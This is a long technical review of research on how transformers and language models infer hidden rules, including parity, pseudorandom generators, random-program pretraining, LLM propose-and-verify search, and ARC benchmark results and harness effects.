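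So no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length. A wide enough one can still compute it up to some chosen length, and the proof does not apply to a fixed small number of hidden positions. Two layers are enough with unrealistic features, such as position markers that depend on the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues build a four-layer transformer without such features, but they chose its weights by hand, which does not show that SGD would find them.

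### Supplying the intermediate steps

Training becomes much easier if the examples include partial results. Suppose the hidden rule is the parity of 16 of 30 positions, which gives about 145 million candidate rules. A teacher who knows the positions can pair them up and label each example with the eight parities of those pairs, then pair those results to get four more parities, then two, and finally the answer. Each new label is a parity of just two earlier values. At the first level there are only 435 possible pairs, and a 2-parity produces a strong signal in the gradient.

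*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement, starting from a 2024 result by Kim and Suzuki for parities whose number of hidden positions grows in proportion to n. Without intermediate labels, a gradient method with polynomially many examples and steps does no better than chance if its gradients contain small, unfavourable errors. With the labels, even a one-layer transformer learns the task efficiently, but it then has to write out all the partial parities, its "chain of thought", before it can answer.

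Huang and colleagues show how to remove the written steps again. The first stage of training includes all the partial parities. Each later stage replaces the lowest remaining level with blanks, so one more layer of the network has to compute that level internally. For k hidden positions, this takes log₂ k stages, compared with k − 1 for the usual method, which removes one step at a time. Each layer only has to learn which two values to combine. The values are +1 or −1, so attending equally to two of them gives an average of ±1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. A fixed function turns this average into their product.

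Slightly more than n² examples per stage are provably enough, with a single gradient step at each stage. In an experiment with 30 bits and 16 hidden positions, a four-layer transformer was trained for 500 steps per stage. The loss jumped whenever a level disappeared, then fell back to almost zero. After 2,000 steps the network was right on every validation example, using only the original bits, and its attention had settled on the correct pair at every node of the tree.

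However, the network had a lot of help. Huang and colleagues fixed everything except the attention weights, and matched the connections between layers to the levels of the tree in advance. Producing the partial labels also requires knowing the hidden positions. Anyone with those labels could find each first-level pair by checking 435 candidates. The theorem therefore explains how a network can learn a procedure from worked solutions, but not how it could discover one without them.

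A weaker form of help is to show only part of a solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a task that chains parities. The input is 16 bits, X₁ to X₁₆, and the model must write 16 pairs Yᵢ, Zᵢ. It can choose each Yᵢ freely, but each Zᵢ must be the parity of Xᵢ, Yᵢ and Zᵢ₋₁. Random guessing gets the whole sequence right on average once in 65,536 tries.

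Supervised training on 1,024 worked solutions taught Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, their format but not the rule. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model generated its own answers, and training strengthened those that earned a reward. A fully correct answer earned 1 and a correctly formatted one 0.1. The reward stayed at 0.1 because fully correct answers were too rare to learn from.

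AdaBack starts each answer with the opening part of a correct solution and lets the model finish it. The next round reveals less of the solution if the model usually succeeds on that example, and more if it usually fails. When only the last pair is missing, a guess is right half the time, so rewards are frequent. Once the model can complete the last pair, it can work on the last two, and so on. A model trained this way learned the whole task in under 700 iterations. With an earlier method that also reveals partial solutions but doesn't adapt to the model's success, the reward had reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

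Besides making rewards frequent, the hints show the effect of flipping one bit of an example, which makes a hidden parity easy to find. From the same opening, the model sometimes writes Y₁₆ = 0 and sometimes Y₁₆ = 1, and the correct Z₁₆ changes with it while everything else stays the same. This shows that Y₁₆ is part of the parity, so only two of the three positions remain unknown. Amani and colleagues estimate that a statistical query learner needs on the order of L² examples for three unknown positions and L for two, where L is the number of input bits.

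That estimate is too rough to predict the experiment, since 16² is 256 and the model had 1,024 examples. By counting alone, 21 examples would identify which three of the 47 earlier digits determine Z₁₆, so the supervised model had ample data but still did not learn the rule. AdaBack also improved results on several sets of mathematics problems, but Amani and colleagues report that neither AdaBack nor ordinary reinforcement learning helped models whose earlier training had already covered most of the problem types.

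## Training a network on a whole family of generators

Each of the networks so far had a single rule to learn, and training stored that rule in the weights. Researchers can also train a network on sequences from many generators with different settings, then give it the start of a sequence from a generator with new settings. The weights no longer change at that stage, so the network can learn about the new generator only from the numbers in its input, called the context. This is in-context learning, which also lets a language model pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

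The person who assembles the training set now chooses the space of procedures. Suppose the set contains sequences from LCGs with modulus 2048 and random settings. After seeing some numbers x, the network minimises its log loss by giving 550 a probability equal to the share of training sequences beginning with x that continue with 550. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the general argument that, with enough data, this share approaches the prediction of a mixture of all the generators in the set, where each generator's starting weight is how often it occurs there.

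If an LCG has a full period and a known modulus, its first three numbers determine the multiplier and the increment, so this ideal network would predict every number from the fourth onwards correctly. Real networks need far more context.

### Linear congruential generators with unseen settings

Tao and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 sequences that shared one modulus. They tested them on full-period sequences with 64 multipliers and 64 increments that they had kept out of the training set. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input gave the network no hint that 1326 is even or that it is larger than 431. For m = 2048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough. (An attention head is the part that decides which earlier positions to read from.)

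Large moduli would require billions of symbols if each number had its own, so Tao and colleagues used a few base-256 digits per number for large moduli. Given enough context, two-layer networks perfectly predicted sequences from generators with settings not seen in training, for moduli up to 2³². Training the largest network took 22 hours on four graphics processors.

The networks learned to copy before they learned the rule. They first became accurate on sequences that repeat within the context. Accuracy on longer periods rose much later, at the same time as accuracy on unseen settings, in another case of grokking. A network that Tao and colleagues trained only on short-period sequences never generalised, while one trained only on long-period sequences generalised without the delay.

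### Looking back a power of two

Tao and colleagues then worked out much of what the one-layer network computes. Suppose it has seen the nine numbers of the running sequence and has to predict the tenth. Its attention goes most strongly to the number 2ᵏ places before the target, for the largest power of two that the context allows. Here that is eight places back, at 1326. In binary, 1326 and the correct answer are

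1326 = 10100101**110**

550 = 01000100**110**

and the last three digits agree. They have to, because the three lowest digits repeat every eight numbers. The network can copy them without any information about the multiplier or the increment.

After only seven numbers, the furthest useful number to look at is four back, which gives two digits. The eighth number makes a third digit available, the sixteenth a fourth, and so on. Measured accuracy also jumps whenever the context length reaches a power of two. Overall accuracy is the product of the accuracies on the eleven digits, so each new digit multiplies it by some factor.

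Copying alone would still be a poor method. After 128 numbers it supplies seven digits out of eleven, and guessing the other four succeeds once in 16 tries. But looking back at regular intervals also makes the higher digits easier to predict. Every fourth number of the running sequence, ending at the target, gives

1326, 1162, ?

The step is −164, and taking it again gives 998. The true answer is 550, but both numbers leave a remainder of 38 when divided by 64, so this crude extrapolation gets the last six binary digits right. It does so for every full-period LCG with this modulus, because the error is the step times a⁴ − 1. The step is always divisible by 4 and a⁴ − 1 by 16, so the error is always divisible by 64.

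The experiments show that the network combines several earlier numbers, but not that it computes this particular sum. When Tao and colleagues blocked all attention except the strongest link, the network still copied the low digits but no longer got the high ones right. Restoring the second-strongest link, which reaches half as far back, improved the copying but did little for the high digits. The high digits depend on many weaker links at intermediate distances.

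The network also had to learn binary digits, since its input represented each value as an arbitrary symbol. It stores each symbol as a list of numbers, and the direction in which these lists vary most separates odd values from even ones. The next two directions sort the values by their remainder on division by 4. For the modulus 7776, which is 2⁵ × 3⁵, the network learned digits in both base 2 and base 3.

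### When the modulus is new as well

A harder version of the task trains networks on many moduli and tests them on others. Networks with fewer than three layers failed, however wide they were. Tao and colleagues leave open whether these networks cannot express the solution or training fails to find it.

A theorem in Li and Zeng (2025), *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, is consistent with this threshold. It constructs a one-layer transformer with one head that computes an LCG, but the multiplier, increment and modulus are built in, so the transformer infers nothing. Li and Zeng also trained a 12-layer network on outputs of the Mersenne Twister and reached nearly perfect accuracy, but they measured it on the training data, and a network of that size could have memorised a set of 256 or 4,096 sequences.

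In a four-layer network, Tao and colleagues found one head that reads from the largest numbers in the context, which gives a rough lower estimate of the modulus. When they replaced its output with the one it gives for a sequence with modulus 1024, the network often predicted numbers below 1024. Other heads specialise in remainders for particular primes. For the modulus 2352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7², removing the head that handles 7 destroyed the base-7 digits and did less harm to the other digits.

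A rough estimate of the modulus can be enough to find it exactly. In one example the estimate was 2033 and the network was copying five binary digits, which suggests that 32 divides the modulus. Dividing 2033 by 32 gives 63.53, which rounds to 64, and 64 × 32 is 2048. Tao and colleagues consider this account plausible but say the later steps remain unclear. The same reasoning would fail on the nine numbers of the running sequence. The largest is 1531 and the repeating digits show only a factor of 8, so rounding would give a modulus of 1528, which is less than 1531. Euclid's algorithm gets 2048 from the first five numbers.

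The largest experiment of this kind used a six-layer network and 32,768 moduli below 65,536. The results depended on the base in which the numbers were written. Base 256 favoured moduli that are powers of 2, and base 243, which is 3⁵, favoured powers of 3. So whoever sets up the training determines part of the inductive bias by choosing the base.

### Generators that scramble their output

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, moved on to O'Neill's PCGs, which scramble an LCG's state before printing. They trained networks on three kinds of PCG and on LCGs that print only their high digits. In the variant they studied most, XSLRR, a 16-bit state such as

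10110010 01101100

produces an 8-bit output in two steps. The generator first compares the two halves and writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 11011110. It then rotates this to the right by the number in the top three digits of the state. Here they are 101, or 5, so the last five digits move to the front and the output is 11110110. Each output can come from 256 different states.

Networks trained on one kind of generator predicted the outputs of generators with unseen settings almost perfectly after 128 outputs. A single network trained on all the kinds needed more context but was over 90% accurate by the 512th output. Its internal activations separated the kinds by the 128th output, although the training data had no labels for them.

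Hiding most of the output reduced accuracy surprisingly little. When an LCG with a 16-bit state showed only its highest bit, a network predicted the 256th output with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That bit has a period of 65,536, so the context never contains a full cycle to copy from. But the 255 earlier outputs supply one bit each, well above the 45 bits needed to specify the multiplier, increment and seed.

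Training became the obstacle at larger moduli. With m = 2²⁰ and random starting weights, the loss barely moved in 75,000 steps, and the network got only 4% of predictions right at the 640th output. Tao and Barkeshli then started from the weights of a network trained for m = 2¹⁸ and mixed in a few sequences with that smaller modulus, 1% at first and none by the end. Accuracy at the same position reached 97%. The same procedure for m = 2²² gave 93% at the 1,279th output. A longer run from random weights might also have succeeded, since these plateaus resemble the ones in parity training, where progress was invisible for most of the run.

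The networks' representations group outputs by how many zeros they contain and how many separate runs those zeros form. Rotation changes neither count (if the ends of the string are joined), so 00001111 and 11000011 fall into the same group. The grouping is the same at every modulus, which may be why starting with a smaller generator helps, since the network has already learned the grouping when it moves to a larger one.

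### How much context, and how much computing

Both studies measured how the necessary context grows with the modulus m.

| Task | Largest modulus | Accuracy required | Growth of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCG, modulus as in training | 2³² | 100% | about m^0.25 |
| LCG, new modulus | 2¹⁶ | 60% | m^0.24 to m^0.33 |
| PCG (XSLRR), modulus as in training | 2²² | 90% | ½·m^0.5 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their accuracy levels differ. For PCGs, the exponent depends on the accuracy level. It falls to about a third if the network only has to beat guessing by a fixed factor.

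Algebra can recover an LCG from five outputs, or sometimes a few more, if the modulus m is unknown, and from three if m is known and the period is full. Those counts do not rise with m, whereas a network's context grows about 16-fold when m goes from 2¹⁶ to 2³². For PCGs, Tao and Barkeshli calculate that about five outputs contain enough information to identify the settings and the state, but their networks used 128 at m = 2¹⁶.

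The default generator in NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, is an XSLRR with a 128-bit state. If the square-root law held at that size, a network would need 2⁶³ outputs in its context, or about nine quintillion. A 22-bit generator is also weak, since even an ideal generator needs 36 bits to pass BigCrush.

Tao and Barkeshli describe their task as beyond published attacks, because those attacks assume that the attacker knows the multiplier. One such attack recovers the state of NumPy's generator from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 processor hours. The networks don't need to be given the multiplier, but their training data supply the modulus and examples of the scrambling, and nobody has shown that the method works at close to 128 bits.

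The networks compare more favourably with brute force. Trying every multiplier, increment and compatible state takes about 3.75·m^2.5 operations, while the number of operations needed to run a trained network grew only as m^0.53 in these experiments. For m = 2¹⁶, the paper's formulas give about four trillion operations for the search and under seven billion for the network. But the network must first be trained, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations with the reported settings, as many as half a million brute-force searches. At m = 2²², training the whole chain of networks takes as many operations as roughly 140 searches. Training a network is therefore worthwhile only for someone who has many sequences to predict, though the number needed falls quickly as m grows.

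### Pattern extraction, search or something else?

Training fixes the distances from which the network copies digits, because the same distances work for the whole family of generators. When the network copies the three lowest digits from eight places back, it uses a repetition in the data, as pattern extraction would, but it does not work out the distance from the nine numbers.

A formula can do the same job. Every full-period LCG with modulus 2048 satisfies

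xₜ ≡ 7xₜ₋₁ − 21xₜ₋₂ + 35xₜ₋₃ − 35xₜ₋₄ + 21xₜ₋₅ − 7xₜ₋₆ + xₜ₋₇ (mod 2048)

whatever its multiplier and increment. Each difference between neighbours is a times the one before, so taking differences of the differences multiplies them by a − 1. After seven rounds of differencing, what is left is (a − 1)⁶ times an ordinary difference. Since 4 divides a − 1, and 4⁶ = 4096 is a multiple of 2048, the result is zero. Putting the first seven numbers of the running sequence into the formula gives −15,280, which is 1104 modulo 2048, and 1104 is the eighth number.

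This formula predicts perfectly without trying candidates or working out the settings, because whoever derived it had already used facts about the family. For m = 2³², a similar formula needs 17 numbers, and one more each time the modulus quadruples. So a fixed procedure can predict from little context, and the growth as m^0.25 comes from the particular procedure that training found.

Arguably, the search took place during training, when SGD searched for weights that would work across the family. "Compiled search" is a reasonable name for the result if it means that the weights now encode a procedure for the family. That procedure takes little computation but uses more data than an explicit search through the possible LCGs, which would need only three numbers, so the network is not simply running that search very fast. Unlike an explicit search, the network would still output a prediction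 if the numbers came from dice.

### Training on random programs

The family can be much larger than one type of generator. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs to approximate Solomonoff's mixture. That mixture is uncomputable, but it is easy to sample by running coin tosses as a program on a universal machine and recording the output. In practice, they limited the programs' length, running time and output, which gives a computable version of the mixture.

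They prove that the samples converge to this version as their number grows. A network trained on them would converge too if it could represent the mixture and if training found the right weights, but they call both assumptions unrealistic. The LCG results show how badly the second can fail, since the ideal predictor for an LCG needs three numbers and the trained network does not come close to it. In their experiments, larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on random programs transferred some of what they learned to other tasks. On a simpler family, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, the largest networks matched the known optimal predictor.

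Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that changing the sampling probabilities preserves universality, as long as every program keeps a positive probability and a few mild conditions hold. Their adjusted sampling produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let a second network, the generator, adjust the probabilities during training. The generator writes programs in a minimal universal language, and the learner trains to predict their output. They first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, but random bytes are the hardest to predict and the learner can learn nothing from them. They instead made the reward high when training on a program's output would push the learner's weights in the directions they have moved over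 the second half of training so far. This reward is low for output that the learner has mastered, which hardly moves the weights, and for noise, which moves them in unrelated directions.

Both networks started from random weights, and neither trained on any real data. Even so, the learner's predictions of text, images, music and speech improved steadily with more computing, roughly as a power law. They improved much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed distribution that favours short ones. One reason is that useful programs rarely turn up. Among 164 million programs from the fixed distribution, Cowsik and colleagues found sequences that rise in equal steps but none like 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, where each number is three times the last modulo 256 (an LCG with an increment of zero). The generator network had produced one by round 256 of training, while random sampling would need more than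 53,000 rounds on average. The difference comes from the weights on short programs rather than from universality, since both methods can in principle produce every program.

The learner could also learn new tasks from its context, such as reversing strings or adding two numbers. On the addition task, it got the four low binary digits right after about four examples and the four high ones after about eight, the same order as in the LCG experiments. Networks trained on the fixed distribution showed little ability to learn new tasks from context.

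These experiments used small networks, with fewer than 25 million weights and a context of 4,096 bytes. Cowsik and colleagues used real text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate, so real data had a slight influence. Networks trained on artificial grammars still did better on text and code. A network also cannot learn facts about the world from self-generated data, however much it trains on. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) uses real data more directly. It searches for a Python program whose output prepares a transformer for a particular dataset, and scores each candidate program on part of that dataset.

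*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer on random programs in a simplified version of Python. The transformer then correctly executed programs that people had written, including binary multiplication. It received the program as part of its input, whereas a network that predicts a sequence receives only the output, so this result concerns running a program rather than inferring one.

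Even a perfect sample of random programs would not explain why a network succeeds on sequences it has never seen. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch argument applies here too. In the PCG experiments at m = 2¹⁶, for example, the training set contained one in every 512 valid pairs of multiplier and increment. The researchers chose the family of generators, but generalizing from those pairs to the rest relied on a bias in the network and in SGD.

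## Letting a language model propose the programs

A language model has trained on large amounts of code that people wrote for a purpose, so the programs it writes when shown examples are very different from random strings of symbols. Singhal and colleagues use such a model to choose which programs a search should try, a method they call LLM-PV, for "propose and verify".

### Propose, run and choose

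The learner splits 200 labelled examples in half. It gives the model the first 100 in a prompt that requests a short Python function to explain them. The model answers the same prompt up to five times, starting afresh each time. Ordinary software then runs each proposed program, discards any that fail or repeat an earlier one, and counts the errors of the rest on the 100 held-out examples. The learner returns the program with the fewest errors. It never passes the error counts back to the model, so the held-out examples remain an independent check.

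The model can be wrong most of the time without harm, provided that one of its proposals is good. Let p be the probability that a single proposal has an error of at most ε. All k proposals miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and to keep this below δ/2 the learner needs

k ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p)

The other half of δ covers the risk that the held-out examples give a misleading picture of some proposal. With m held-out examples, the returned program has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most

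ε + 2·√(ln(4k/δ) / 2m)

For 95% confidence with five proposals, p must be at least 52%. With 100 held-out examples, the second term is then 35 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 4,800 held-out examples. If p is only 1%, the learner needs 368 proposals instead of five, but the number of held-out examples needed for the same 5 points rises only to about 8,200.

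The guarantee is better for a program that makes no mistakes on the held-out examples. With five candidates and 100 examples, the finite-class bound limits its error to 4.6% at 95% confidence. The evidence is stronger still for a parity, because a wrong parity would pass all 100 checks with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The method is useful only if p is enormously larger than 2⁻¹¹⁹, the probability that a random string of 17 ASCII characters is the formula of the running generator. Nobody knows how to calculate p for a given model and rule, so we can't use the guarantee to predict whether the method will work and have to run experiments instead.

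### What it recovered from 200 examples

The main experiments used GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model from OpenAI, on inputs of length 100. Each of the two labels applies to half the examples in a task, so guessing gets 50%. The table gives percent accuracy on new inputs. In the first two columns, the model proposes programs, with and without the ability to run code while it works. In the third, it can run code but labels each new input directly, with all 200 examples in its prompt. The last column is the best result from three small language models, which Singhal and colleagues either trained from random weights or fine-tuned from already trained weights.

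| Task | Programs, can run code | Programs, cannot run code | Direct answers, can run code | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 100 | 100 | 99 | 52.2 |
| 3-parity | 100 | 50.1 | 75 | 54.3 |
| 10-parity | 100 | 50.4 | 79 | 51.3 |
| Palindromes | 100 | 50.0 | 91 | 51.6 |
| Bracket matching | 100 | 79.9 | 59 | 52.7 |
| Rule 30, then parity | 100 | 50.2 | 46 | 50.8 |
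| Primality | 100 | 52.9 | 62 | 58.9 |
| Shifted primality | 80.6 | 64.0 | 56 | 60.3 |
| SHA-256 parity | 50.1 | 50.2 | 46 | 51.2 |

In bracket matching, each pair of bits stands for one of four brackets, and the label is 1 if every bracket closes properly. The primality task uses 100-digit numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the last digit doesn't reveal the answer. In shifted primality, the label indicates whether the number plus 47 is prime. In the rule 30 task, the label is the parity of the row produced by one step of that cellular automaton.

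More training data did not fix the networks' failures. Singhal and colleagues trained a network with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples of each of three tasks. On 10-parity, it labelled 99.8% of its training strings correctly but only 50.7% of new ones. On the rule 30 task, it reached 99.9% on new strings of length 20 but 50.3% at length 25. The training set covered almost a tenth of the roughly one million strings of length 20, but only 0.3% of those of length 25. On primality, accuracy stayed at about 60% at every length. The statistical query limits on gradient training make the parity result unsurprising, although they do not strictly apply to a network trained at this precision.

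The second column is more surprising because the same language model, given the same examples, did no better than chance on 3-parity and palindromes when it could not run code. Although it had the concept of a palindrome, it apparently could not identify the right rule without a way to test candidate rules on a hundred strings of a hundred bits each. The open-weight models DeepSeek-Coder-33B and OLMo-3-32B also recovered the parity of all the bits without running code, but almost nothing else.

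Two automated machine-learning agents, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, also stayed near chance on most tasks, even though they used the same GPT-5-Thinking and had the same ability to run code. They search for a good trained predictor, such as a set of decision trees, so their hypothesis class effectively did not include the right rule.

When answering directly, the model scored 79% on 10-parity, about what a model would get if it worked out the rule in 58% of the questions and guessed at random in the others. It has to start again for each question, which took 54 seconds on average. The 10,000 test strings would therefore take 150 hours, whereas LLM-PV finds a program once and then runs it.

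The results also depend on the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could also run code, matched GPT-5-Thinking on the parities, palindromes and primality but scored only 80.7% on bracket matching and 52.9% on the rule 30 task.

On five ordinary tabular datasets, including one for predicting income from census answers, LLM-PV did about as well as standard methods. Singhal and colleagues had randomly rescaled the columns so that the model would not recognise the datasets. Such data probably have no exact short rule, so searching for programs offers less advantage.

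### How it found ten positions among a hundred

Five proposals cannot cover 17 trillion candidates, so the search must have happened within a proposal. The prompt stated that the inputs were binary strings of a certain length with binary outputs, and asked for a concise Python function that represents the relationship directly and is not a trainable model. It did not mention parity or the number of hidden positions, but it did reveal that a short exact rule was worth looking for, which excludes most of what a statistician would try. Five rewordings of the prompt gave the same 100% on 10-parity, primality and the rule 30 task.

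The model's record of its work on 10-parity shows that it found the positions by Gaussian elimination. With only 100 examples of 100 bits, elimination often leaves two or four parities that fit the data instead of one. The wrong ones typically use about 50 positions, so the correct rule, which uses ten, is easy to identify as the shorter program. The wrong ones would also fail on the held-out examples.

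The language model proposed parities as the family of rules, and Gaussian elimination, a textbook algorithm, then found the ten positions. Someone who already suspected a parity could have skipped the language model. Elimination needs correct labels, so suspecting a parity would not have been enough if some labels had been wrong.

The rule 30 task required more improvisation. The model first tried parities and then general linear rules, but both failed. It then tried features such as the first and last bits and the number of places where a 0 immediately precedes a 1, and found a combination that fitted every example. A suitable combination can be derived algebraically. Modulo 2, "A or B" equals A + B + AB, and after substituting this into rule 30 and adding up the row, nearly everything cancels. The label is the parity of the number of places where a 0 immediately precedes a 1, reversed if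 the last bit is 1. For 10110, there is one such place and the last bit is 0, so the label is odd. Applying rule 30 directly gives 10101, which has three ones, so its parity is also odd.

The model is unlikely to have memorised this rule in that form. It reached the rule by widening its hypothesis class each time a narrower one failed.

### Checking a rule on longer inputs

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues gave every method 200 examples of length 10 and tested the results on lengths up to 100. The trained networks often did well at length 10, but their accuracy fell towards 50% as the strings grew. The programs from LLM-PV stayed much more accurate, and they remained perfect on 3-parity and on pattern matching, which tests whether a string contains a certain short sequence. A program that loops over its input works at any length, while these networks had no training on positions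 past the tenth.

A test of this kind can expose a rule that merely summarises the training inputs. But examples of length 10 do not determine what should happen at length 100. The ninth position of ten is also the second from the end, so a Python program can refer to it as x[8] or x[-2]. Programs that differ only in this choice agree on every string of length 10, but at length 100 they read different bits and compute parities that disagree on half of all strings. The successful programs must have indexed from the left, a bias they shared with the experimenters and did not get from the examples.

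A test can distinguish two rules only if it uses an input for which they give different outputs. It therefore helps to write down the rival rules first and then look for such inputs.

In the running sequence, a new test can easily fail to distinguish a learner that has found the formula from one that has stored the full cycle of 2048 numbers. The two agree on every later term, even after a change of seed, because every possible seed lies on the same cycle. If the multiplier changes from 293 to 297, the first learner only has to replace one number in the formula, but the stored cycle is useless.

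All such checks need correct labels for the new inputs. The experimenters had these labels because they wrote the rules. Outside a laboratory, someone has to measure the labels or compute them with a slower method known to be correct.

### Recognising a famous rule

Parity, palindromes, matching brackets and primality are standard topics in programming courses, so a model that had only learned to recognise them could do well on these tasks. Shifted primality is the best test of whether the model can do more than that. Its rule, that the input plus 47 is prime, is barely longer than the rule for primality, but an ordinary primality test fails here. If a number plus 47 is a large prime, the number must be even, so testing the inputs for primality finds no primes.

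GPT-5-Thinking scored 80.6% on this task, and between 77.9% and 86.7% with the five reworded prompts. None of these six runs found the rule, since a program that tested x + 47 with any good primality test would have scored 100%. Singhal and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method often discovers transferable structure instead of memorising patterns, which seems too generous.

A reasonable guess is that the programs instead checked only for small prime factors. Suppose none of the shifted numbers in the test set is divisible by 2 or 5, as in the ordinary task. A program that only checks whether x + 47 has a prime factor between 3 and 29 will accept every large prime and reject 61% of the composite numbers. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is then 80.6%. Checking factors up to 47 raises the accuracy to 83.0%, the score for two of the five prompts. The match may be a coincidence,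 but a short list of small divisors would produce scores of this size.

The record of a run on ordinary primality with 100 examples fits this account. The model's rules based on single digits and digit sums failed. Rules based on remainders after division by small numbers then matched most of the examples, which suggested a sieve. Finally, the model tried Miller–Rabin, a standard fast primality test, which matched them all. The shifted task contains the same clues in a less recognizable form. An input labelled prime never leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, of 2 on division by 7 or of 8 on division by 11. These are the remainders of −47, but they do not look like signs of primality to a learner who has not thought of adding a constant.

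A learner that had thought to try rules of the form "x + c is prime", with c between −100 and 100, would have finished in seconds. There are 201 such rules, and checking them all against 100 examples takes 20,100 primality tests. Almost certainly only c = 47 would fit. The language model had enough examples and computing time, but it failed to propose the right space of rules.

GPT-5-Thinking seems to recognise the family of a rule and work out the settings, and it does well when the family is familiar. 10-parity has too many possible sets of positions to memorise, so the model had to infer the right one, though within a family it already knew. When the family needed a small unfamiliar change, the model found only an approximation. On SHA-256 parity it could not find even that, because the labels give no partial clue to the right computation. GPT-5-Thinking is no longer among the strongest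 models, and a newer one might well try adding a constant. The experiment would then need a less obvious change.

### Grid puzzles with a handful of examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, gives far fewer examples and uses no famous formulas. Each puzzle usually shows two to five coloured grids, each paired with the grid that a hidden rule turns it into. The solver must produce the output for one more grid. The rules involve ideas such as symmetry, gravity, counting and finding a path.

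Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, used these puzzles to compare writing a program with predicting the output directly. One system learned to write the program behind a puzzle, while the other learned to write the output grid without stating a rule. Both started from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and were trained on the same puzzles. People had written 100 Python programs, each of which solved one puzzle and could generate new grids for it. Language models recombined these programs into 100,000 new puzzles.

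When the first system met a new puzzle, it wrote up to thousands of programs and kept those that reproduced all the examples. If none did, the combined system used the second system's prediction. These are the shares of 400 puzzles solved within two tries:

| Set-up | Writes programs | Predicts directly | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First models, 2,048 programs per puzzle | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
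| More training data, 20,000 programs, extra computing for direct prediction | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Small budget, a few hundred programs | 14.0% | 32.3% | 36.5% |

The two systems mostly solved different puzzles. When Li and colleagues retrained them from different random starts, each kept solving much the same puzzles, so chance does not explain the difference. Programs did better at counting and at rules that combine several steps, while direct prediction did better at judgements that people make at a glance but find tedious to define in code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. In theory both systems should converge with unlimited training data, so the difference reflects what each learns from a limited amount.

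Programs have the advantage that they can be checked against the examples, but a few examples don't expose every wrong program. About 9% of the programs that reproduced all the examples still gave the wrong answer for the new grid. About half of these errors came from puzzles where most of the programs that fit the examples were right, so a majority vote would remove them. LLM-PV uses 100 held-out examples to reject wrong programs, but an ARC puzzle has none to spare.

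The small-budget row shows how much worse the program writer does when it can try fewer candidates. The average person solved 60.2% of the puzzles, and the best person solved nearly all of them. Compared with people, the systems did better on the puzzles that people find hardest and worse on the easiest ones.

That year's competition results supported the same conclusion. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on the annual contest, the best entries that used only one of the two methods scored around 40%, and all the top entries combined both.

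Since then, scores have risen quickly. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, replaced the original in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public, with no training, solved each of its puzzles. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the contest, listed scores of 24% for the winning entry, at $0.20 per puzzle, and 37.6% for the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*), which only matched earlier top scores.

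### When the learner must act to get its examples

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, is a different kind of test. The first two versions hand the solver its examples. In the third the solver plays an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, and has to find out both the rules and the goal by acting. It chooses its own examples, which can make a hidden rule much easier to find, as with the rule that combined a majority and a parity. But every action counts against it. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained, the score for a level was

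(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A system that needs ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1% for that level. A score of 30% here and a score of 30% on ARC-AGI-2 measure different things.

All the leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember.

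| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between requests | notes that the model chooses to write | the model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed |
| Purpose | the same conditions for every company's models | each model with its own company's memory features |
| GPT-6 Astra, best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, lowest score across effort settings | 17.5% | 96.7% |

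The gap therefore shows how much depends on keeping what the model has already worked out, rather than showing progress over time. Under the Standard harness, the model has to write the game's rules into notes for later use, and it must rediscover anything it leaves out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning.

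Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer but excludes software built for the benchmark, The Decoder reported. A hand-made harness can contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with such a harness on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, while the 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do in normal use.

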